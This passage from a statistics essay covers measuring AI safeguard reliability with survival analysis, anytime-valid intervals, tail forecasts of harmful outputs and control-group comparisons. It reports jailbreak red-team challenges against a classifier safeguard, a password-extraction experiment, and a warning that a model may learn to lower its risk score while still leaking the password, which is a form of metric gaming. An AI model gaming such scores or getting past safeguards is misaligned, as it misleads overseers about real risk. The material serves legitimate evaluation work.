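A smaller *surrogate* model predicts the scores for the whole pool. The method then picks questions at random, favoring those where the prediction is likely to be wrong, and gets the real score for each. It corrects the predicted average using the error on each picked question, divided by the probability of picking that question. This weighting is similar to the inverse-probability weights for censored runs. An e-process turns the corrected values into a confidence sequence, and the evaluation stops when the interval is five percentage points wide.

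In the paper's synthetic test, nominal 95% intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the evaluation stopped. Cer-Eval groups questions using the same results from which it computes the interval, and its guarantee does not allow for that. The e-process methods missed between 2.1% and 3.0% of the time, which is within the 5% that a 95% interval allows but suggests that their intervals are wider than necessary.

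| Benchmark | Questions in pool | Scores needed, plain e-process | Scores needed, *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie-review sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The savings of 54% to 62% are relative to another method that allows stopping at any time. An evaluator who fixed the sample size in advance would need at most about 1,540 scores for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width, so being able to stop at any time still requires two to four times as many. That is a large increase for a simple pass rate, and the evaluator could often avoid it by choosing a sample size and keeping to it.

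The paper also includes one safety test, which measured the toxicity of a model's continuations of sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. *CELEUS* needed a median of 529 scores, compared with 745.5 for the plain e-process. The paper notes that this comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because one of its settings was the best of five tried on the same prompts. The average toxicity was 4.7%, so an interval five percentage points wide could run from about 2% to 7%. That may be precise enough for a toxicity score, but it would be of little use for a safeguard that must fail less than once in a thousand runs.

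The stated limits are fairly serious for small evaluations. The guarantee covers the average over the pool of questions. Extending it to real use requires a pool drawn at random from that use, and a model that was fixed before the drawing. It also requires widening the interval on each side by

√(ln(80) / (2N)),

where N is the size of the pool, for scores between 0 and 1 and the settings in the paper. With 100 questions that adds 15 points on each side, even if the evaluator scores all of them, and it takes more than 3,500 questions before an interval five points wide is possible at all. The guarantee also applies to an exact calculation, while the experiments used a grid of candidate values that only approximates it. And it protects the interval, not the single best estimate, which can still be biased when the results decide when to stop.

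## Follow-up shorter than the period of use

Suppose the team fixes the number of runs in advance, nobody interrupts any of them, and all ten reach 40 hours without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the probability of failure within 40 hours is 25.9%, and the earlier sections give no reason to distrust it. But if customers will leave the agent running for 400 hours, the team has observed only the first tenth of the period of use.

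### From 40 hours to 400

The probability that all ten runs last 40 hours is S(40)^10, or exp(−10 × H(40)), where H is the cumulative hazard. Setting this to 5% gives the largest cumulative hazard that is still compatible with the clean record:

H(40) = 2.996/10 = 0.2996.

To get from H(40) to H(400), the team has to assume something about the hazard after hour 40. The usual choice is the *Weibull distribution*, in which

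H(t) = (t/s)^k.

The scale s stretches or compresses time, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes. It falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. (The fuel pumps in the first section had a shape of 1.5.) Making t ten times as long multiplies H by 10^k, so

upper bound on failure by 400 hours = 1 − exp(−0.2996 × 10^k).

The bound is 61% (1 − exp(−0.947)) for a shape of 0.5, 95% (1 − exp(−2.996)) for a constant hazard, and effectively 100% (1 − exp(−29.96)) for a shape of 2. All three bounds use the same data, which contain no failures and so give no information about whether failures come early or late.

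More runs of the same length lower all three bounds, but how many the team needs depends on the assumed shape. To show that fewer than 10% of 400-hour runs fail, the team would need 90 clean 40-hour runs if k is 0.5, 285 if it is 1 and 2,844 if it is 2. Twenty-nine clean 400-hour runs would be enough for any shape. No number of 40-hour runs can rule out a failure that only becomes possible later, for example because the agent's notes outgrow its memory after a week.

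### Ten runs of 40 hours or one of 400

Both plans give 400 hours of exposure. If the hazard is constant, they are interchangeable, so the 95% bound above is the same as the bound from a single clean 400-hour run (1 − 0.05^(1/1)). If the hazard changes over time, they estimate different quantities.

| Hazard | Failure by 40 hours, from ten clean 40-hour runs | Failure by 40 hours, from one clean 400-hour run | Failure by 400 hours, from ten clean 40-hour runs | Failure by 400 hours, from one clean 400-hour run |
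|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 26% | 61% | 61% | 95% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 26% | 26% | 95% | 95% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 26% | 3% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| Unknown | 26% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

The ten short runs cover ten tasks or sets of instructions, so they are better at detecting an agent that behaves badly from the start on some of them. Only the long run can detect slow deterioration, but it is a sample of one. A team with 4,000 hours available would probably do best with mostly 40-hour runs and a few 400-hour runs.

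### How long the trials were watched

Many reports give a median follow-up so that readers can judge how long a period the data cover. For the original ten runs, with two failures and four interruptions, the median of the observed times is 21.5 hours. This figure is misleading because it counts the run that failed at hour 6 as only six hours of follow-up, although the team was ready to watch it for 40. Early failures therefore make a safeguard's test look shorter.

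The *reverse Kaplan–Meier* method swaps the roles of failure and censoring. It treats the end of observation as the event, and a failure as censoring that prevents the team from seeing that event. In the ten runs, the share still under observation after hour 18 is 56%, the same figure used in the censoring weights, and the last four runs all end at hour 40. The median follow-up is therefore 40 hours, so the team would have watched a typical run to the limit if it hadn't failed.

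In *Real‐world treatment patterns of metastatic non‐small cell lung cancer patients*, Shenolikar, Liu and colleagues (2022) used this method on American insurance claims. Patients stayed on the drug osimertinib for a median of 17.8 months, compared with 8.7 and 10.5 months for two older groups of drugs. But the median follow-up for osimertinib was only 9.8 months, because American regulators did not approve it as a first treatment until April 2018 and the data ended in May 2020. The 17.8-month figure therefore comes from the minority of patients whom the data covered for long enough.

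The osimertinib median is sensitive to a small change in how stopping is defined. The study counted a patient as having stopped after a gap of more than 60 days in supply. With a gap of 90 days, the osimertinib median rose by 6.5 months, to 24.3, while the other two moved by two months or less. The share of patients who had stopped within 12 months is more reliable. It was 29.5% for osimertinib and nearly 50% for the older drugs, and it stayed lower for osimertinib in every check.

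In a more extreme case, *Neoadjuvant serplulimab combined with chemotherapy in locally advanced driver gene-negative squamous NSCLC*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed 30 lung cancer patients for a median of 8.89 months and saw six events (progression, recurrence or death). The abstract gives a median event-free survival of 29.97 months, which is also the longest follow-up of any patient. The estimated curve was still at 75% after 24 months, so it must have fallen to 50% or lower at the very end, when almost nobody was left at risk. The curve never fell that far in an analysis that excluded the two patients without surgical results. Lin and colleagues call the survival data immature, but a reader of the abstract would think that median event-free survival was about two and a half years.

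Restricted mean survival time avoids this trap because it uses only the period that the trials cover. For the ten runs, the area under the survival curve up to 40 hours is

6 × 1 + 19 × 0.889 + 15 × 0.711 = 33.6 hours.

On average, a run lasts 33.6 of its first 40 hours without a failure. Over 400 hours, the same data are consistent with an average anywhere from 33.6 hours, if every remaining run fails just after hour 40, to 290 hours, if none of them fails.

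### When the curve goes flat

It is tempting to read a flat stretch at the end of a survival curve as a sign that the remaining trials are safe for good. *Cure models* make this idea explicit. They divide the trials into a share π that will never fail and a remainder that eventually will:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t),

where Sᵤ is the survival function of the trials that can fail. The name comes from cancer research, where some patients really are cured. Some AI cases may be similar, such as requests that a model will refuse however often someone repeats them.

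If the flat end of the ten-run curve means that 71.1% of runs are immune, the probability of failure by hour 400 is still 28.9%. If the hazard is constant instead, that probability is 1 − 0.711^10, or 97%. Both models give the same survival probability at hour 40, 71.1%.

In the early 1990s, the statisticians Ross Maller and Xian Zhou proposed a test of whether follow-up is long enough to support a cure model. It starts from the gap between the last failure and the longest observation, which is 40 − 25 = 15 hours here. It then counts the failures in a window of the same length that ends with the last failure, from hour 10 to hour 25. If several failures occurred in that window and none in the equally long gap after it, failures have probably stopped. With N failures in the window and n trials in all, the p-value is roughly

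(1 − N/n)^n.

The window contains one failure, so the result is 0.9^10, or 35%, and the team can't conclude that it watched for long enough. If both failures had fallen in the window, the result would have been 11%. Passing the test at the usual 5% level takes at least three failures in the window, so a team with ten runs and two failures can't pass, and with no failures there is no window to count in. The test also assumes that the failure times have no large gap in them. A second cause of failure that begins at hour 60 would not appear in the data, so a passing result would not show that the team had watched for long enough.

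### A hip that wore out

A well-known case of late failure in medicine is the ASR, a metal-on-metal artificial hip from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. DePuy sold one version that capped the patient's own bone and another, the ASR XL, that replaced the whole joint. American regulators cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial. As the implants wore, they released metal debris into the surrounding tissue, and many patients needed *revision*, a second operation to replace the implant.

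DePuy recalled both versions in August 2010, after the joint registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had revised about 13% of the total hips and 12% of the caps within five years. Data presented to the British Hip Society the next year showed much higher revision rates for the ASR XL, 21% after four years and 49% after six. Langton and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating failure rate of the ASR total hip replacement*, found that 48.8% of the total hips and 25% of the caps had failed within six years.

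If the hazard had been constant, 21% at four years would have meant 30% at six. A Weibull curve through the two British Hip Society figures has a shape parameter of about 2.6, which implies that only 4% of patients would have had a revision within two years. A two-year trial would then have looked quite reassuring, and extending its result at a constant hazard would have predicted 11% at six years, less than a quarter of the actual figure.

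The recall made surgeons look for damage and operate sooner, which may explain part of the rise. The gap between the registry and the specialist centers also suggests that their patients differed. But debris builds up with every step a patient takes, so a rising hazard is physically plausible. An evaluator of an AI agent should likewise ask whether anything accumulates during a run, as notes, permissions, half-finished changes and uncorrected mistakes might.

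### A half-life for AI agents

The best-known claim about how an AI agent's hazard changes during a task comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord used METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Ord argued that a constant chance of failing per human-minute explains the decline about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Each agent would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

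The model has a plausible mechanism. If failing any step of a task ruins the whole task, and the agent rarely recovers from mistakes, then success falls exponentially with the number of steps. Under the model, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

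Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so the ratio is between 0.17 and 0.25, which is below 0.32. In a Weibull model, these ratios correspond to shape parameters between 0.63 and 0.82, which would mean a falling hazard.

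In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shape parameters below 1, which mean a declining hazard, for every model. Most were around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. Ord found the consistency across models convincing.

The change matters most for high reliability. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, then at a constant hazard it would complete 99% of tasks that take a person just under nine minutes. With a shape of 0.6, that task length falls to about 30 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR declines in its paper to give confident figures even for 95%.

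### Long tasks are not late hours

A curve of success against task length resembles a survival curve, but each point comes from different tasks, not from following the same runs over time. An eight-hour task may differ from a one-hour task in many ways besides length.

If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the long tasks that an agent still completes are mostly easy ones. An analyst who fits a single Weibull curve will then find a falling hazard, even if the hazard is constant within every task. Ord pointed out this possibility in a 2025 footnote. The same illusion made Phi-3 Mini seem safer after five attempts.

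Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, within a broad class of models, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is compatible with any true within-task shape of 0.6 or more, including 1 and 2. Measuring the curve more precisely would not narrow this range.

Repeated runs of the same task might. Let Z stand for a task's difficulty, so that an agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). If two runs are independent, the probability that both succeed is

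exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The probability of succeeding twice at a task equals the probability of succeeding once at a task of equal difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long, where k is the shape. At a constant hazard (k = 1), succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is four hours long when k = 0.5 and about 85 minutes long when k = 2. The equation holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over any mix of difficulties.

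Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data. The median estimates for the strongest models were multiples of about 1.3 and 1.4, which suggest a rising hazard. No model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. Runs launched together may share a fault, which would make the hazard seem to rise. But when the analysis used only pairs of runs from different batches, the intervals for all five of the strongest models in the older release still lay entirely in the rising range. A separate analysis that Zhao cites also suggests a rising hazard. The task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than the length at which it succeeds in a single attempt, whereas a constant hazard predicts that it would be four times shorter.

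The results from the newer release are less clear. Only three of the five models with enough data gave the same result across batches, and when Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten strongest models did. The method also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties, which nobody has verified. A multiple below 2 could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao concludes that the data can't distinguish between the two explanations, and that doing so requires testing the same task at several lengths.

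So most of the evidence for a falling hazard has not held up, and the evidence for a rising one is suggestive at best. Ord's constant hazard remains a reasonable starting point for guessing how success changes with task length, but it doesn't justify assuming that a safeguard's failure rate at hour 400 will match its rate at hour 40. All of these studies measure whether an agent completes its task, and it can fail without doing harm or do harm while succeeding.

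### At least 16 hours

When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could give the model's 50% time horizon only as "at least 16 hours", because 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long.

The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond them, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve and a few results at its end. Suppose for simplicity that those five tasks alone determined the position of a log-logistic curve with a typical slope of 0.8. Three successes in five would put the horizon at 27 hours, and four would put it at 90 hours. METR's actual fit uses every task, but the others are mostly easy for such a model.

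METR's result for Mythos Preview is in effect right-censored, like a run that reaches its limit without failing. If the model's true horizon is much longer than 16 hours, a chart that plots it at exactly 16 will understate the trend. Running the same five tasks another hundred times would establish how well the model does on those five, but METR needs more long tasks, and timing each one takes a skilled person at least two working days.

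### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype. A failure was a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that makes the model answer a whole set of forbidden questions in detail. The 183 active participants found none in an estimated 3,000 hours or more.

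If exposure is measured in hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attack. That is a good result for a test of this size, but a modest guarantee for a popular product. If attackers around the world spend 1,000 hours a day on the system, the bound is consistent with about one universal jailbreak a day. Even one may be enough to cause widespread misuse, since whoever finds it can publish it for others to use.

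The bound also assumes that an attacker is equally likely to break the safeguard in every hour of work. That chance probably rises as the attacker learns how the safeguard behaves, so a test in which 183 participants averaged about 16 hours each is weak evidence about one expert who works for 300 hours.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. Anthropic estimated that 339 participants spent 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 1.5.

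Someone broke the safeguard in the second test, but this is consistent with the earlier result. If both systems failed at the same rate, a single success in the combined 6,700 hours would have had a 55% chance of falling in the second test. The systems and testers differed, though. The prototype had refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic changed it before the public test. That test had eight questions instead of ten, and anyone could take part.

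A redesigned successor followed in January 2026. Anthropic reported that testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The upper bound is 3/1,700, or 1.8 per 1,000 hours. This is higher than the prototype's because the test was shorter, so it doesn't show that the successor is worse. Pooling all three tests would give one failure in 8,400 hours and a much tighter interval, but the result wouldn't describe any of the systems tested. Whether the older results should count as prior evidence about the new system depends on how much Anthropic changed.

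### Forecasting the worst query

A language model can also handle far more queries in deployment than in testing. A developer might test it on a thousand queries and then serve a billion. If none of the thousand fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows up to three million failures in a billion queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same thousand queries by measuring how likely each one is to produce a harmful answer. A model's answers vary at random, so a query that produces a safe answer once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate it directly from the model without waiting for the answer to appear.

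The method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Rank the scores and estimate how rare each of the ten highest is. The highest of a thousand is roughly a one-in-a-thousand score.
3. Fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of its rarity.
4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters in deployment.

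On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-a-hundred query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one-in-a-thousand query has one in ten thousand. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 6.1 for the one-in-10,000 query, which is a probability of 0.2%. Two more divisions give 6.5% for the one-in-a-million query, far higher than the probability for any query in the test.

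Extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of distribution. The straight line is still an assumption about unobserved data, like the Weibull shape. The calibrated bounds of Davidov and colleagues needed no such assumption, but they could never exceed the sampling cap.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and treated 100 to 1,000 of them as the evaluation. For the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, the forecast probability was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve also underestimated the probability 72% of the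 time, compared with 34% for the line.

The tests never went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, because checking a billion queries would cost too much. The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the forecast covers growth in the number of queries but not the new kinds of queries that appear as attackers adapt and users find new uses.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

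Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* why these forecasts miss. One cause is noise in the ranking, which usually makes them too high. The method treats the highest of a thousand scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800. The line therefore climbs too steeply. This fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased method. The abstract of an earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction". A different formula for estimating rarity can remove this bias.

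The error in the other direction is harder to fix. If deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test missed, the line describes only the common kinds. In one of the experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, no analysis of its results can reveal them. Curvature in the tail of the true relationship can also make the forecast too high or too low.

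Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real data, using user prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. A developer who relied on the supposed bias toward caution would have underestimated the risk every time. An offensive first word is a mild failure, and all the prompts came from one collection, so the result may not hold for more serious failures.

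Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank roughly eightfold. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters. They warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, and they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training. When they checked longer replies, they found no such leaks in 8,064 samples.

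## Comparing an intervention with its absence

A low failure rate doesn't show that a safeguard works, because the rate might be just as low without it. In AISI's cybersecurity test, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, even with the developers' misuse filters switched off. If someone had added a useless new safeguard before the test, those five models would still have taken no unsanctioned actions, and people would probably have credited the safeguard.

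To measure a safeguard's effect, a team needs a *control group*, a set of otherwise similar runs without the safeguard. The team should assign tasks to the two groups at random, test the same version of the model in both, and keep the grader from knowing which group a run belongs to. Without random assignment, an engineer who believes in the safeguard can easily end up giving it the simpler tasks.

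### Ten runs in each group

Suppose every run is complete, and the agent fails in none of ten runs with the safeguard and in four of ten without it. Fisher's exact test fixes the total at four failures and calculates how likely a split this extreme would be if the safeguard made no difference. Of the 4,845 ways to choose which four of the 20 runs fail, 210 put all four failures in the runs without the safeguard, a probability of 4.3%. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this, so the two-sided p-value is 0.087, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With five failures without the safeguard and still none with it, the p-value would be 0.033.

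| Failures in 10 runs with the safeguard | Fewest failures in 10 runs without it for p below 0.05 | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.023 |

If the agent fails in two of ten runs with the safeguard, it has to fail in at least eight of ten without it for the test to detect a difference.

Fisher's test is conservative. Its less conservative mid-P version gives a p-value of 0.043 for no failures with the safeguard against four without it, so a team that picks between the two tests after seeing the data can pick its conclusion. An interval for the difference in failure rates is more informative than either p-value. Calculated from the two Wilson intervals, it runs from 4 to 69 percentage points, so the safeguard might prevent a failure in one run out of 25 or in two out of three.

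*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If a safeguard halves the failure rate from 20% to 10%, Fisher's test with ten runs per group detects the change about 1.2% of the time. Even for a reduction from 50% to 10%, the power is only 30%. Ten runs per group are enough to detect a reduction as large as 80% to 10%, for which the power is 84%.

For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

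n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the safeguard. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. For 20% and 10%, n is about 196. Fisher's test needs roughly 219 because of its caution, or 438 runs in all. Halving a rate of 2% takes about 2,300 runs per group, so a safeguard against rare failures is very hard to test this way.

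A small comparison that finds no significant difference is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguard is useless. If it does find a significant difference, it can greatly exaggerate the size. With ten runs per group, a significant result requires an observed gap of at least 50 percentage points, so if the true gap is ten points, every significant result exaggerates it at least fivefold. Drug trials that stop early for benefit exaggerate the drug's effect for much the same reason.

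### Running the same tasks both ways

A team can often save runs by *pairing*, which means running each task once with the safeguard and once without. If both runs fail, or neither does, the pair doesn't favor either side. The comparison depends on the *discordant pairs*, where only one of the two runs fails. If the safeguard makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When six discordant pairs all favor the safeguard, the exact two-sided p-value is

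2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031.

Five such pairs give 0.063, so six is the minimum for significance at the 5% level.

Suppose a team runs 20 tasks both with and without the safeguard. Twelve lead to a failure both ways, two are safe both ways, and six lead to a failure only without the safeguard. An analyst who ignores the pairing compares 12 failures in 20 with 18 in 20 and gets p = 0.065. The paired test gives p = 0.031 because it removes the variation between hard and easy tasks.

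Pairing can also make the comparison slightly less sensitive. If ten tasks produce five failures without the safeguard and none with it, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.033 and the paired test gives 0.063. Pairing helps when some tasks are much more dangerous than others, which is common in tests of AI agents. But the team should commit to one analysis before it sees the results.

Pairing, which means running each task both with and without the safeguard, helps most when the safeguard causes no new failures and each task always turns out the same way under the same conditions. If such a safeguard lowers the failure rate from 20% to 10%, about 78 tasks, or 156 runs, give 80% power to detect the difference. In the worst case, every task has the same risk of failure and outcomes vary at random from run to run, so pairing barely reduces the number of runs needed.

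### The log-rank test

Four of the original ten runs were interrupted, so Fisher's test doesn't suit them. The usual way to compare two groups with censored data like these is the *log-rank test*. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a 1977 guide, says the origins of the name are "not worth understanding".

Suppose the team also made ten control runs. Six failed, at hours 2, 5, 9, 15, 22 and 33. Of the other four, one stopped early at hour 12 and three reached the 40-hour limit. At each failure, the analyst counts the runs still at risk in each group. If the safeguard made no difference, the failure would be equally likely to occur in any of these runs, so the expected number of failures in the safeguard group at that point is the group's share of the runs at risk.

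| Hour | Group that had the failure | At risk with safeguard | At risk without | Expected failures with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Without | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Without | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 6 | With | 9 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 9 | Without | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 15 | Without | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 22 | Without | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 25 | With | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 33 | Without | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

If the safeguard had no effect, its group would be expected to have about 4.1 of the eight failures. It had two. Each failure adds a variance equal to the product of the two groups' shares, or about 0.25, for a total of 2.0. The gap of 2.1 failures is 1.5 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of 0.14, so the difference is not statistically significant even though the control group had three times as many failures.

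The same counts give an estimate of the *hazard ratio*, which is the hazard with the safeguard divided by the hazard without it. *Meta‐Analysis Using Time‐to‐Event Data*, a tutorial on combining trials, gives the formula

hazard ratio = (observed / expected with the safeguard) / (observed / expected without it).

Here the estimated hazard ratio is (2/4.1)/(6/3.9), or 0.32, so the safeguard appears to remove about two-thirds of the hazard. The variance of the ratio's logarithm is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the expected counts, which gives a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.3. The data are therefore compatible with the safeguard preventing nine in ten failures or making failures somewhat more likely.

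Like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the test assumes independent censoring. Its result could be misleading here if operators watched the unprotected runs more nervously and stopped more of the risky ones.

### When one group has no failures

A hazard ratio can't be estimated reliably if the safeguard group has no failures, because the formula gives exactly zero whether the group had ten runs or ten thousand. In a Cox model, the likelihood keeps rising as the ratio shrinks towards zero, so the software either stops at an arbitrary tiny number or reports an error. Yoneoka and Saito (2015), in *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data*, describe this *monotone likelihood* and warn that even large studies may have too few events for reliable estimates.

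A common remedy is *Firth's correction*, which adds a small penalty to the likelihood. With a single yes-or-no feature, it works roughly like adding half a failure to each group. Suppose all ten runs with the safeguard reach the 40-hour limit without failing, while four of the ten control runs fail before it. The corrected hazard ratio is about 0.09, with an interval from under 0.001 to almost 0.9. *Using threshold Cox models to estimate change points in exposure-response relationships* applies the correction to lung disease data in which more than 99% of the observations are censored.

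Firth's correction produces a finite estimate but can't supply missing information. In *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients with few deaths, the standard model gave enormous hazard ratios for tuberculosis status and no usable interval. The correction reduced the ratio to 7.6, with an interval from 0.7 to 1,041.

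The log-rank test can be computed when one group has no failures, but its p-value may be wrong. For the four failures against none, the usual normal approximation gives p = 0.029. If the analyst shuffles the "safeguard" and "control" labels among the 20 runs and counts how often the result is at least as extreme, p is 0.087, the same as in Fisher's test. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* also uses shuffling, because the approximation is unsuitable for very unequal groups, especially when one has fewer than five patients. A computer can do the shuffling in seconds, so there is no good reason to rely on the approximation in a small evaluation. However, shuffling requires the censoring to follow the same pattern in both groups.

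### Comparing the groups at a fixed time

A hazard ratio summarizes the whole period in one number, which can be misleading if the safeguard's effect changes over time. For example, a safeguard might cause some failures in the first hour and prevent many more later. The team can avoid this problem by choosing a time in advance and comparing S(t) for the two groups at that time. At 40 hours, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the failure probability is 28.9% with the safeguard and 65% without it, a difference of 36 percentage points.

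The standard interval uses the sum of the two Greenwood variances and runs from −11 to 83 points. It has the same faults as Greenwood's formula for a single group. *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (Fay, Mateja and Grieco, 2026) includes an example in which all 20 vaccinated catfish survived a parasite and all 20 unvaccinated ones died. The standard interval for the difference in survival there runs from 100% to 100%, and the intervals for several other measures are undefined.

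They prefer *melding*, which combines the beta product intervals for the two groups. The analyst draws a value of S(t) from each group's beta product distribution, takes the difference, and repeats this many times. The lower limit on the safeguard's benefit uses draws from the pessimistic distribution for the safeguard group and the optimistic one for the control group. The upper limit reverses them. The melded interval for the catfish is 75% to 100%. For the agent, it is roughly −28 to 79 points, so the team can't rule out that the safeguard does harm. Without censoring, melding gives the same p-values as Fisher's test.

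Each limit of a 95% interval should be wrong at most 2.5% of the time. Fay and colleagues simulated trials of 60 to 300 subjects with four patterns of failure and light or heavy censoring. They also calculated the error rates directly for some uncensored trials.

| Method | Error at one limit (target 2.5%) |
|---|---|
| Melded beta product | Below target in every case, usually far below |
| Melded beta product, mid-P version | Usually closest to target, but sometimes 5% or 6% under very heavy censoring |
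| Standard (Greenwood) | More than three times the target with groups of 30 and 60 and no censoring |
| Adjusted hybrid, a modified variance formula | Over 11% with 300 per group and very heavy censoring |

With the smallest groups, of 12 and 24 subjects, the standard and adjusted hybrid methods sometimes covered the true difference less than 85% of the time instead of the intended 97.5%, even after corrections for survival estimates of 0 or 1.

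Even in a large trial, the standard interval can mislead if few subjects remain at the chosen time. In a colon cancer trial with more than 300 patients in each of two groups, the standard and melded intervals for the gain in survival barely differed at six years. By eight years, only seven patients in one group and 12 in the other were still at risk. The standard interval was 4 to 30 percentage points, which looks like a clear benefit, but the melded interval was −2 to 35, which includes zero.

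Fay and colleagues recommend melding when valid coverage is the priority and its mid-P version otherwise. Nobody has proved that melding always keeps its coverage, and other statisticians have found that it doesn't when comparing medians, which is a different problem. For a claim that a safeguard helps, melding without the mid-P adjustment seems the better choice, since its main fault is missing some real benefits.

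### Old runs and hard cases

Sometimes a team skips the control group and compares runs that use the safeguard with earlier runs that didn't. These *historical controls* save the work of running a control group, but other things may also have changed, including the model, the instructions, the tasks and the grader. Suppose the agent's actual failure rate is 20% both before and after the safeguard is added. If the old grader caught every failure and the new one catches half, the recorded rate falls from 20% to 10% even though the safeguard had no effect.

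Doctors sometimes have to use historical controls because withholding a treatment would be unethical or there are too few patients. Evaluators of AI agents have less justification for using them, because they can usually load the old version of the model and run it again.

A second trap is testing a safeguard on the cases that failed most often without it. Suppose every task in a large collection has a 20% chance of failure on each run. The team runs each task three times without a safeguard and picks out those that failed at least twice. About 10% of the tasks qualify, and they failed in 69% of their runs. If the team then adds a safeguard that does nothing and runs the same tasks again, their failure rate still drops to 20%.

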